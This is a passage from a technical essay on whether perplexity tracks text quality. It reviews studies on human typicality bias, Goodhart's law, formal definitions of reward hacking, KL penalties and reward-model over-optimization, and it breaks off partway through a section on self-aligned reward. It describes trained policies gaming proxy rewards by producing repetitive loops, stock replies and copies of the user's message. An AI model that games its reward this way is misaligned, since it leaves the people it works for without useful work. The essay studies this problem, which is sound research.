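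The human ratings were noisy. Only 136 of 550 crowdworkers passed a qualification test that the researchers introduced after early raters misread the labels. Even among qualified raters, Fleiss's kappa for paired comparisons was 0.20, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Each point on the published curve averages five passages of similar likelihood, which removes much of this noise. Likelihood would therefore predict the rating of a single passage less well than the smooth curve suggests.

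### Text of average predictability

To explain the rise and fall, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* that human-like text is about as surprising as readers expect, so that much less surprising text is boring and much more surprising text is hard to follow. They measure a text's surprise by its negative log-probability and compare it with the model's entropy over whole texts, which is the average negative log-probability of the model's own samples.

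The most probable text can be very unlike the text that people usually write. A biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time shows why. In 100 flips, the single most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a log-probability of about −51. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails has a log-probability of about −67, so it is millions of times less probable. But there are so many sequences with about 60 heads that nearly every run produces one of them.

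Meister and colleagues tested the proposal on stories written by a medium-sized GPT-2 with further training on examples, and on news summaries written by BART, another pretrained model. For each task, five annotators rated 200 texts per decoding method on a scale from 0 to 7, judging stories for fluency and naturalness, and summaries for quality and accuracy. The researchers estimated the expected surprise for each prompt or article from 100 samples drawn from the model.

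Human-written texts and the best-rated machine texts clustered around the model's entropy, while the worst-rated texts were mostly too predictable. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy were rated significantly higher on average than the rest. The pattern for stories also held when the researchers divided by length. Annotators ranked the human-written text first in 47% of cases and tied for first in another 16%, so comparing machine texts with human writing also meant comparing them with highly rated writing.

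Human text is close to the model's entropy partly because of training, since a model that imitates human text well should assign it about the same probability as its own samples. How close the best-rated machine text is to the entropy is more informative. But most decoding methods favor probable text, and fewer than 5% of the rated texts were less probable than the range around the entropy. The comparison therefore mainly shows that readers disliked text that was too predictable, and is a much weaker test of whether they dislike text that is too unpredictable.

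Zhang and colleagues' results also show that average predictability doesn't guarantee good ratings. Plain random samples have average predictability by definition, but their raters liked these samples least. For the prompt with a published histogram, ratings peaked at a probability higher than that of 99.5% of random samples, whereas Meister and colleagues found the best text close to the average sample. The two studies used different models, text lengths and rating questions, so a perplexity that marks good text in one setting may not do so in another.

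### Changes that affect perplexity more than quality

Some changes to a text greatly alter its perplexity for reasons that have little to do with quality. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, using GPT-2 Large and 2,786 passages from well-regarded Wikipedia articles. Instead of collecting human ratings, they assumed that the original passages were good and that meaningless repetition would make them worse, which is reasonable for the edits they made.

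Repetition lowered perplexity. The original passages had an average perplexity of 412. Adding one more copy of the last ten tokens reduced the average to 36, and adding 12 copies reduced it to 4.8. A few extreme passages inflated the original average, but adding 12 copies lowered the perplexity of every passage.

Repeating only the last token lowered the average perplexity from 412 to 235 but raised perplexity for 70% of the passages. Models often assign a low probability to a word's first repetition. Once the repetition is long enough to form a pattern, they assign increasingly high probability to more of it.

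Short passages had much higher perplexities than long ones, mostly because the model had little context for predicting them. For example, two sentences about the Roman emperor Nero, 17 and 10 tokens long, had perplexities of 77 and 188 separately, but the combined text had a perplexity of 61. From these figures, the second sentence's perplexity must have fallen from 188 to about 40 when it followed the first. This effect should be weaker when perplexity serves as a reward, because all rollouts in a group have the same prompt as context.

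Punctuation had a surprisingly large effect on perplexity. In a version of the data that included the shortest passages, removing only the final punctuation mark raised average perplexity from 169 to 280, and removing all punctuation raised it to 690. Readers might struggle with text that has no punctuation, but they would hardly notice a missing final full stop. Perplexity changed most for short texts, where one token makes up a larger share of the average.

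### Better models and likelier responses

Perplexity tracked human judgments much more closely in tests of Google's chatbot Meena. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained versions of the model that differed in size, design and length of training. They measured each version's perplexity on human conversations held out of training and asked people to judge its replies.

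The judges decided whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. The Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific. In one test, five crowdworkers judged each reply to 1,477 fixed conversation openings. In another, crowdworkers had 100 open-ended conversations with each version.

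Versions with lower perplexity did better in both tests. A straight line relating perplexity to SSA explained 93% of the variation between versions in free conversation and 94% on the fixed openings. These correspond to correlations of about −0.96 or stronger, which is very strong for an automatic measure of conversation. The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, had an SSA of 72%, compared with an estimated 86% for people. Adiwardana and colleagues say they don't know whether the trend continues at lower perplexities.

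The result compares different models, so it doesn't show that a given model's lower-perplexity replies are better. A model that predicts human replies better has learned more about conversation, so its own replies tend to be better too. A low-perplexity reward instead compares replies from a single model, and there the correlation between low perplexity and quality could be zero or negative even if it is almost perfect across models.

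The same paper contains an example in which the two comparisons give different results. Adiwardana and colleagues asked a version with a perplexity of 10.2 why it liked the ocean. Beam search found replies with high likelihood. The top one asked the user why they didn't like the ocean, and most of the others were variations on not liking the ocean but loving it. Random sampling found replies with much lower likelihood, including one about moving to Hawaii and studying marine biology. The researchers describe the beam-search replies as repetitive and uninteresting and the sampled ones as diverse and rich in content. This is only one prompt, without ratings, but the model was one of the best by perplexity, which had correlated so well with human judgment.

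The table captions describe the printed scores as log-probability per token, but the sampled replies score between −13 and −18. Even a model that assigned the same probability to every token in the 8,000-token vocabulary would average about −9, so the scores can't be ordinary per-token averages for sensible text from a good model. They still give the order in which the researchers ranked the replies.

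Meena applied a mild preference for likelihood by sampling 20 candidate replies and returning the most probable one. This method seldom selects the extremely probable replies that beam search finds, so Meena could benefit from the preference without constantly repeating itself.

Ratings of conversation also depend on what raters are asked to judge. To show this, Adiwardana and colleagues built a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a conversational model from the same period. They judged none of the bot's replies specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. A safe, predictable reply can therefore score well if raters judge only whether it makes sense, but badly if they also judge whether it is specific.

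### Human preference for familiar text

More recent evidence suggests that people do favor responses with higher likelihood when they evaluate AI assistants. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They connect it to psychological findings that people tend to like what they have seen before, and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful and better.

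The researchers tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that human annotators rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, then computed each response's mean log-probability under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, which are much larger and newer than GPT-2.

Their model of the human rating is

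$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how well the response does the task, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model, and $\epsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is positive, annotators give more likely responses higher ratings than their quality alone would justify. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM. Estimates this far from zero would be extremely improbable if $\alpha$ were zero.

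The estimated effects look smaller when converted into win rates. The fit uses the same logistic formula as a reward model. If the log-probabilities entered it in nats per token, without rescaling, a response with 2.7 times lower perplexity would win about 64% to 66% of comparisons, and one with 10% lower perplexity would win about 51% or 52%. A large dataset can clearly establish such a preference even though likelihood is a weak predictor of which response a person will choose in any one pair.

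Whether this preference is a bias depends on what else differed between the responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues treat correctness as the true value of a response, but two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, completeness or tone. Clear writing may be both more helpful and more predictable to a base model, in which case some of the effect would reflect real quality, and likelihood would track it. The experiment can't distinguish this from a preference for familiar wording that doesn't help the reader.

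Either explanation suggests that likelihood is related to human preference. But if familiarity sways annotators, their ratings partly reflect the predictability that perplexity measures, so the agreement between ratings and perplexity makes the likelier response look more useful than it is. Collecting more ratings wouldn't fix this. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated preference reward can preserve the bias toward conventional responses.

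### Language models as judges

Developers often replace human judges with a language model to save time and money, which could make the problem worse. A judge model is trained to predict text, so its verdicts may depend on how predictable a response is under that model. Suppose a judge's score equals quality as people see it plus half the response's mean log-probability under the judge. Of two equally good responses with mean log-probabilities of −1 and −2, the first would score half a point higher. A researcher who compared these scores with perplexity would find that lower perplexity went with higher judged quality, even if human readers had no preference for predictable text.

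The overlap would probably be greatest when the judge and the policy are the same or closely related models, because they assign similar probabilities. Evidence that likelihood tracks quality is therefore more convincing when the ratings come from people, and when raters answer specific questions about what the response contributes.

### What a poor correlation means

Likelihood can predict ratings well even when its correlation with them is low, because the usual correlation coefficient measures how well a straight line fits. Suppose five texts have mean log-probabilities of −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1, and readers rate them 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1. The correlation is zero, although anyone who knew the pattern could predict every rating exactly. The correlation is +1 for the three least likely texts and −1 for the three most likely.

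How well likelihood tracks human ratings therefore depends partly on the range of texts tested. Meister and colleagues had many overly predictable texts from beam search, so they could see ratings fall at high likelihood. HelpSteer contains responses that an assistant might plausibly give, so a positive $\alpha$ there doesn't rule out a decline among repetitive responses. The formula for typicality bias is linear in log-probability, so it couldn't show such a decline even if the data contained one.

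The relation also varies with the task. In a conversation or a story, a response can easily be both predictable and unhelpful, but there may be little room for this when a question has one correct answer. Most of these studies used stories, news text, casual chat or translation, so their turning points don't carry over to mathematics. Success on mathematics also wouldn't show that likelihood tracks story quality.

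For training with GRPO, the relevant comparison is between responses to the same prompt. Among the human-rating studies, HelpSteer is the closest to this setting, and it shows a positive but modest relation between ratings and likelihood when current base models compute the likelihood. However, those models were fixed and scored existing text. In training, the policy scores its own rollouts and changes in response to the scores, so it can move from the range where likelihood and ratings rise together into the range where they diverge.

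## What happens when a weakly correlated measure is optimised

An output that appears once in a thousand samples barely affects a correlation measured on them. But if it scores highly, training can make it the most common output, and the correlation can then break down. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, lists this as a cause of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

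### An example with repetitive loops

Suppose that 99% of a model's responses to a prompt are ordinary. Their proxy scores $s$ follow a standard normal distribution, and their utility is $u = 0.3s + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a variance of 0.91, so $u$ has a variance of 1. The other 1% are repetitive loops with a proxy score of 4 and a utility of −3. The proxy could be a rescaled mean log-probability, which would be high for loops because language models predict repetition easily.

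Someone who tested this proxy on random samples would find a positive correlation. The average proxy score is $0.01 \times 4 = 0.04$ and the average utility is $0.01 \times (-3) = -0.03$. The remaining steps are

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s,u) = 0.99(0.3) + 0.01(4)(-3) - (0.04)(-0.03) = 0.178$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = 0.99 + 0.01(16) - 0.04^2 = 1.148, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(u) = 0.99 + 0.01(9) - 0.03^2 = 1.079$$

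$$\mathrm{corr}(s,u) = \frac{0.178}{\sqrt{1.148 \times 1.079}} = 0.16$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, is a simple way to optimize a proxy without training. With four samples, the chance that none is a loop is $0.99^4 = 0.961$. The highest of four standard normal scores averages 1.03, so the winner then has an average utility of $0.3 \times 1.03 = 0.31$. If the four include a loop, it almost always wins, because an ordinary response scores above 4 only about three times in 100,000. The mean utility is therefore

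$$0.961(0.31) + 0.039(-3) = 0.18$$

With 100 samples, the chance of drawing no loop falls to 0.366. The best ordinary score now averages 2.51, for a utility of 0.75, and the mean utility is

$$0.366(0.75) + 0.634(-3) = -1.63$$

| Samples | Chance of no loop | Mean proxy score | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 96% | 1.15 | +0.18 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.77 | +0.13 |
| 20 | 82% | 2.26 | −0.09 |
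| 100 | 37% | 3.45 | −1.63 |

Mean utility peaks at five samples and drops below its starting level at 18. The proxy score rises throughout, so the peak in utility can't be detected from it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a similar example with three possible outputs, where the output with a 2% probability has the highest reward and the lowest true acceptability.

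Whether and how utility declines depends on the kind of error in the proxy. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant gives every response the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. Other errors can cause an immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery. Utility eventually recovers even in the loop example. With a million samples, some ordinary response would nearly always score above 4, and mean utility would be about +1.5. Utility would probably not recover this way under a low-perplexity reward, because the maximum reward is 0 and a loop that the model predicts with near certainty already scores close to that.

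### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart affects every inexact measure. Selecting for a high score also selects for noise that raised the score, so selection still improves the goal, but by less than it improves the measure. Among the ordinary responses above, a score of 2.5 corresponds to an average utility of only 0.75.

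Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the measure no longer relates to the goal in the same way. The loops are an example, as is the likelihood trap, in which human ratings fall once text becomes too probable.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes based on a correlation and the intervention breaks the correlation. In one version, metric manipulation, the person changes the measure directly. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades without teaching them anything. Similarly, padding a reply with predictable filler can improve its perplexity without making the reply better.

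Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras.

Further optimisation of a measure can be useless for the goal or harmful to it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these cases weak and strong Goodhart's law. They prove that which one occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the measure's errors, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer.

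### Two definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates hackable and unhackable rewards with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because a higher reward never means fewer clean rooms. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

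The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, whereas a language model samples its responses, so its policy is stochastic. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. A proxy can therefore rank every response correctly and still be hackable. Suppose responses A, B and C have utilities of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy scores of 0, 1 and 1.5. A policy that writes A or C with equal probability has an average utility of 1.5 and an average proxy score of 0.75. Switching to always writing B raises the proxy score to 1 but lowers utility to 1.

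By this standard, almost every practical reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, because training may never make a harmful switch between policies even when one is possible.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a less strict definition that starts from a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. A reward is a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward on the base policy's behavior. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. In one of the paper's experiments, a policy controlled a few self-driving cars in simulated traffic. Average speed was a reasonable proxy for short commutes under normal driving, but the optimized policy blocked the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could move freely. By this definition,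 choosing the best of 100 in the loop example is reward hacking, but choosing the best of four isn't.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the gain in utility:

$$\frac{\Delta u}{\sigma_u} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta s}{\sigma_s} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\Delta u$ and $\Delta s$ are the gains in utility and proxy score over the base policy, $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_s$ are their standard deviations under the base policy, and $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the new policy has moved. The bound guarantees little when the proxy is weakly correlated with utility. For $r = 0.16$, it is positive only if the proxy gain exceeds 98.7% of the largest gain possible at that divergence. For the best of four samples, it shows only that utility falls by no more than 0.54 standard deviations, although utility rises by 0.20.

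### When a KL penalty protects

Developers often use a KL penalty to keep the policy's outputs close to those on which the proxy was reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies when this works by treating the proxy as utility plus an error.

The penalty can fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the probability of an error above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, so that errors above a million have a probability of $10^{-18}$. A policy could produce one of these responses once in every 100,000 and otherwise behave like the base policy. Its average reward would rise by at least 10 points, at a cost in KL divergence of about

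$$10^{-5}\log\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-18}} \approx 0.0003 \text{ nats}$$

The other 99.999% of responses would be no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, and prove that heavy-tailed errors always allow a policy to reach an arbitrarily high reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence with no gain in utility. If the errors were light-tailed, with a probability $e^{-t}$ of exceeding $t$, the same policy would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

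Kwa and colleagues also prove that the penalty works well if the error is light-tailed and independent of utility. Relaxing the penalty then raises the optimal policy's utility without limit, as long as utility has no upper limit. Independence is essential, as one of their examples shows. In it, the error averages zero at every level of utility but varies only among responses whose utility is between −1 and 1, so the highest scores come mostly from those mediocre responses. They put the limit of average utility at 0, but their formula gives 1, because the better responses within that range need less error to reach a high score. Utility stops growing in either case.

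Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Mean log-probability can't exceed 0, so it has this protection, while self-certainty has no upper limit. But a bounded reward can still have errors that depend on utility, as in the loop example, where the responses with the lowest utility have some of the largest errors.

With a fixed proxy and a penalty coefficient $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{s/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, the share of loops rises from 1% to 25% and mean utility falls to −0.53. For $\beta$ above 0.2, mean utility never exceeds about −0.005, barely better than the starting value of −0.03. The policy at $\beta = 1$ has a KL divergence of 0.97 nats from the base policy, whereas choosing the best of 10 samples gives 1.40 nats and still improves utility, so KL divergence alone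 doesn't show whether a policy has improved.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing the chi-squared divergence instead, because it rises much faster when a rare response becomes common. They tested this on a language model, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The score was 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty. This difference is small, given that the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. Choosing the best coefficient required knowing the true reward.

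### Over-optimization of learned reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as a policy optimizes a proxy. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, instead. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its judgments, then optimized against these proxies with best-of-$n$ sampling and PPO and tracked the gold score.

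The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In these formulas, $\beta$ measures how quickly the benefit wears off and is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. The best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000.

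Larger proxy models were harder to over-optimize. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. In the PPO runs, a KL penalty limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. It had the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They attribute the fall in gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, because simple independent noise would have let the gold score keep rising with the proxy.

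Later studies found similar declines with other kinds of reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replaced the gold score. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from lists of grading criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy rose to 72%.

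The decline can begin when the reported KL divergence is very small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%, while the proxy reward rose and the logged KL divergence was below 0.01. If the logged value is a per-token average, as is common, it would total about 3.6 nats over a 500-token response. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 examples had fallen by 43 percentage points.

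Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much a policy can gain from a given amount of preference data:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the maximum KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true rewards, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p = 1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the square root of $\log M$ predicted the peak gold score very well, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well.

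### When the policy computes its own score

An internal reward changes along with the policy during training, whereas a learned reward model normally stays fixed. Suppose a policy answers a yes-or-no question with a single token, choosing "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4. If the reward is the log-probability of the chosen token, its expected value is −0.67. If training changes the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, the expected reward rises to −0.06. Accuracy rises from 60% to 99% if "yes" is correct but falls from 40% to 1% if "no" is correct, and the reward increases by the same amount either way.

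Optimising an internal reward most closely matches metric manipulation among Manheim and Garrabrant's categories, because changing the probabilities changes the score directly. It also somewhat resembles reward tampering, which Skalse and colleagues describe as a special case of reward hacking in which an agent corrupts the process that generates its reward. But tampering exploits a flaw that the designers didn't intend, while an internal reward is meant to make the policy more confident.

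A KL penalty provides less protection here than it does with a fixed proxy. With the original EM-RL reward, the summed log-probability, the full objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}] = (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}]$$

For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, both terms on the right are largest when the policy always writes the reference model's most probable response. The penalty therefore determines which response the policy ends up with, but doesn't preserve any variety. In the translation model that Stahlberg and Byrne tested, the most probable output was often an empty string.

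The optimal policy keeps some variety only if $\beta$ is greater than 1, and its probabilities are then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/(\beta-1)}$. At $\beta = 2$, reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. EM-RL uses a coefficient of 0.001, so its optimal policy has no variety, and the penalty does little to prevent the policy from moving toward that optimum. A short training run may still stop well before reaching it.

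Internal rewards also add no outside information about utility. With no comparisons, $M = 0$ and the limit derived by Aouad and colleagues is zero. Their theorem doesn't apply directly to a pretrained model, because it assumes a base policy whose choices are unrelated to quality. An internal reward can still help such a model use what it has already learned, for example by taking it from answering a question correctly 60% of the time to almost always. But if the model's probabilities don't match what readers want, nothing in training can correct them, and in the worst cases the training run ends in collapse.

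### Are reward models and human raters any better?

Learned reward models and human raters are imperfect proxies too. The proxies in Gao and colleagues' main experiments were trained on 90,000 comparisons and still failed under enough optimization. Real human labels can add further errors, because people sometimes choose a response that only appears to be what they want. A fixed reward model doesn't receive new information during training either. A good internal reward might well outperform a reward model trained on only a few hundred comparisons.

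But developers can correct a learned reward model after it fails. If a policy starts writing loops, people can rate them poorly, and a reward model retrained on those ratings should give them lower scores. In the loop example, lowering the loops' proxy score from 4 to −4 would raise the mean utility of the best of 100 samples from −1.63 to about +0.75. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting training over a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with fresh feedback, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, assuming their coefficients stay the same in every round. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

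Collecting more rollouts can't correct an internal reward in the same way, because the policy's own probabilities determine the rollouts' scores. As the policy writes more repetitive text, it may become more confident in that text and score it higher. Human raters also make persistent errors, such as preferring familiar wording, but most would notice a response that repeats the same sentence 20 times.

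Developers could also stop training while an internal reward is still helping. In the loop example, this would mean using four or five samples. The proxy score keeps rising past that point, so developers need human ratings or checked answers for at least some prompts to find it. Collecting these for a small test set is much cheaper than for every training prompt, so an internal reward could still save most of the labeling cost.

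## Why rewarding low perplexity produces generic text

Rewarding low perplexity favors repetitive loops and also fluent, polite replies that would suit almost any prompt. These replies are harder to notice than loops because each one looks acceptable by itself. They score well because perplexity depends on the probability of an exact wording. A model can be almost certain to give a specific answer but spread that probability over many possible answers, so that each one is unlikely.

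### One stock sentence against 40 books

Suppose someone asks a model to recommend a good novel. The model names a specific book 80% of the time, with equal probability for each of 40 titles and one wording per title. The other 20% of the time it answers, "It depends on what you enjoy." Each recommendation has a probability of 0.8/40 = 0.02, so the stock sentence is ten times as likely as any single recommendation, even though the model usually recommends a book.

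Suppose we train this model with GRPO, using the original EM-RL reward, which is the summed log-probability. The stock sentence gets a reward of −1.61 and every recommendation gets −3.91. A group of eight rollouts contains at least one stock sentence 83% of the time. If it contains two, they get advantages of about +1.73 and the six recommendations get −0.58, the same as if the stock sentence were the correct answer. If it contains none, all eight rollouts get the same reward and the model doesn't change. The recommendations therefore never get a positive advantage on this prompt, and each update that makes the stock sentence more probable also raises its reward.

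A KL penalty doesn't help much. Even with a coefficient of 2, which is 2,000 times the one in EM-RL, the optimal policy writes the stock sentence 71% of the time, up from 20%.

Perplexity is normalized by length, so a less probable reply can have a lower perplexity if it is longer. If all the replies are ten tokens long, the stock sentence has a perplexity of 1.17 and each recommendation has 1.48. A recommendation would reach a lower perplexity than the stock sentence if it continued for 15 more tokens that the model predicted with certainty. But a useful continuation, such as a reason to read the book, involves further choices, and each choice divides the probability again among the alternatives.

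Other internal rewards also favor the stock sentence in this example. A reward for low token entropy favors it because a rollout that begins "I'd recommend" reaches a position where 40 titles are equally likely, with an entropy of 3.69 nats, and the stock sentence avoids that position. A majority vote treats each title as a different answer, so the stock sentence usually wins.

### Dialogue systems that answered "I don't know"

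Chatbot researchers ran into this problem long before anyone used perplexity as a reward. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a model on film subtitles and used beam search to find its most probable replies. The table shows some of these replies, with their mean log-probabilities converted to perplexities.

| Message | Most probable reply | Specific replies further down the list |
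|---|---|---|
| What is your name? | I don't know. (2.5) | My name is Robert. (4.7); My name is John. (4.9) |
| How old are you? | I don't know. (2.2) | Twenty-five. (5.2); Five. (5.3) |

As with book titles, the model has many names and ages to choose from, while "I don't know" fits a question about either. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) notes that dull replies resemble one another more than diverse replies do.

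Searching for likely replies made the stock phrases far more common than they were in the training data. Only 0.45% of the subtitle sentences contained "I don't know", but four stock replies, two of which begin with those words, made up 32% of the model's output.

A less thorough search helped on a second dataset, of Twitter conversations, where greedy decoding produced replies that were more varied than those from a beam of 200 and overlapped slightly more with human replies. The book example suggests why. Greedy decoding would start recommending a book, because 80% of the probability is on replies that recommend one, and would then have to name a title. A wide beam compares complete replies, so it would find the stock sentence instead.

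### Subtracting what is likely anyway

Li, Galley and colleagues proposed to choose replies by maximum mutual information (MMI), which lowers a reply's score if it would be likely without the prompt:

$$\mathrm{score}(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(y)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability of the reply when the model sees no prompt, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. At $\lambda = 0$ the score is ordinary likelihood. At $\lambda = 1$ it is the log of how many times more likely the reply is with the prompt than without it.

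Suppose the stock sentence about books has a probability of 0.02 without a prompt, and each recommendation has a probability of 0.0001. The question multiplies the stock sentence's probability by 10 and each recommendation's by 200, so at $\lambda = 1$ the stock sentence scores 2.30 and each recommendation scores 5.30. The recommendations score higher for any $\lambda$ above about 0.43.

Bayes' theorem gives a second form of the score, after dropping a term that depends only on the prompt:

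$$(1-\lambda)\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \log p(x \mid y)$$

A separate model computes the last term, the probability of the prompt given the reply. This probability is low for "I don't know" because that reply could follow almost any question.

On the Twitter data, the second form raised BLEU from 4.31 to 5.22 compared with ordinary beam search. The ratio of distinct word pairs to total words generated rose from 0.107 to 0.270. Crowdworkers compared replies to 1,000 messages, with five judges per pair, and preferred the MMI replies by a small but statistically clear margin. However, they had been told to prefer replies that were more specific to the message. The comparison therefore confirms that the replies became more specific, but is weaker evidence that people would prefer them without that instruction. In a separate test, judges gave the MMI replies an average of 3.84 out of 5 for overall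 quality, but they didn't rate the baseline's replies.

Each form of the score has a weakness. The first form, which subtracts $\log p(y)$, penalizes ordinary good English along with stock phrases, and the researchers found that it led to ungrammatical replies. They reduced the problem by applying the subtraction only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the sentence. The second form can compute $p(x \mid y)$ only for a finished reply, so the program has to generate a list of likely candidates and then reorder them, which achieves little if they are all dull. This probably explains why the second form helped less on the subtitle data, where it raised BLEU from 1.28 to 1.44, compared with 1.74 for the first form. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) also lists the time needed to train the backward model as a drawback.

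### When the correction becomes the reward

Li, Galley and colleagues used MMI only to choose among replies from an already trained model. *DialoGPT* (2019) tried it both for this and as a training reward. Sampled replies from the chatbot were reranked by the backward model's $p(x \mid y)$, which is meant to penalize bland ones. The chatbot was then trained by reinforcement learning with the same probability as the reward. The reward rose steadily, but the chatbot easily ended up just repeating the user's message.

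A copy of the message is the best possible reply by that measure, because nothing makes the message easier to guess. Reranking causes this problem much less often, since a handful of samples from a normal chatbot seldom includes an exact copy. The reward also left out the forward likelihood $p(y \mid x)$. Including it might have discouraged copying at first, since people rarely answer a message by repeating it.

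Rewards other than likelihood can also lead to such replies. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (2022), the rewards came from networks trained to score conversations. The chatbots typically ended up copying parts of the conversation or giving one fixed reply to everything, and the fixed reply was a grammatical sentence for all but one of the scoring networks. A reward for low perplexity, however, favors stock replies from the start, even if the chatbot finds no flaw in a trained network.

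### Self-aligned reward

A recent method applies the same correction to reasoning models. Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, compare a response's perplexity with and without the question:

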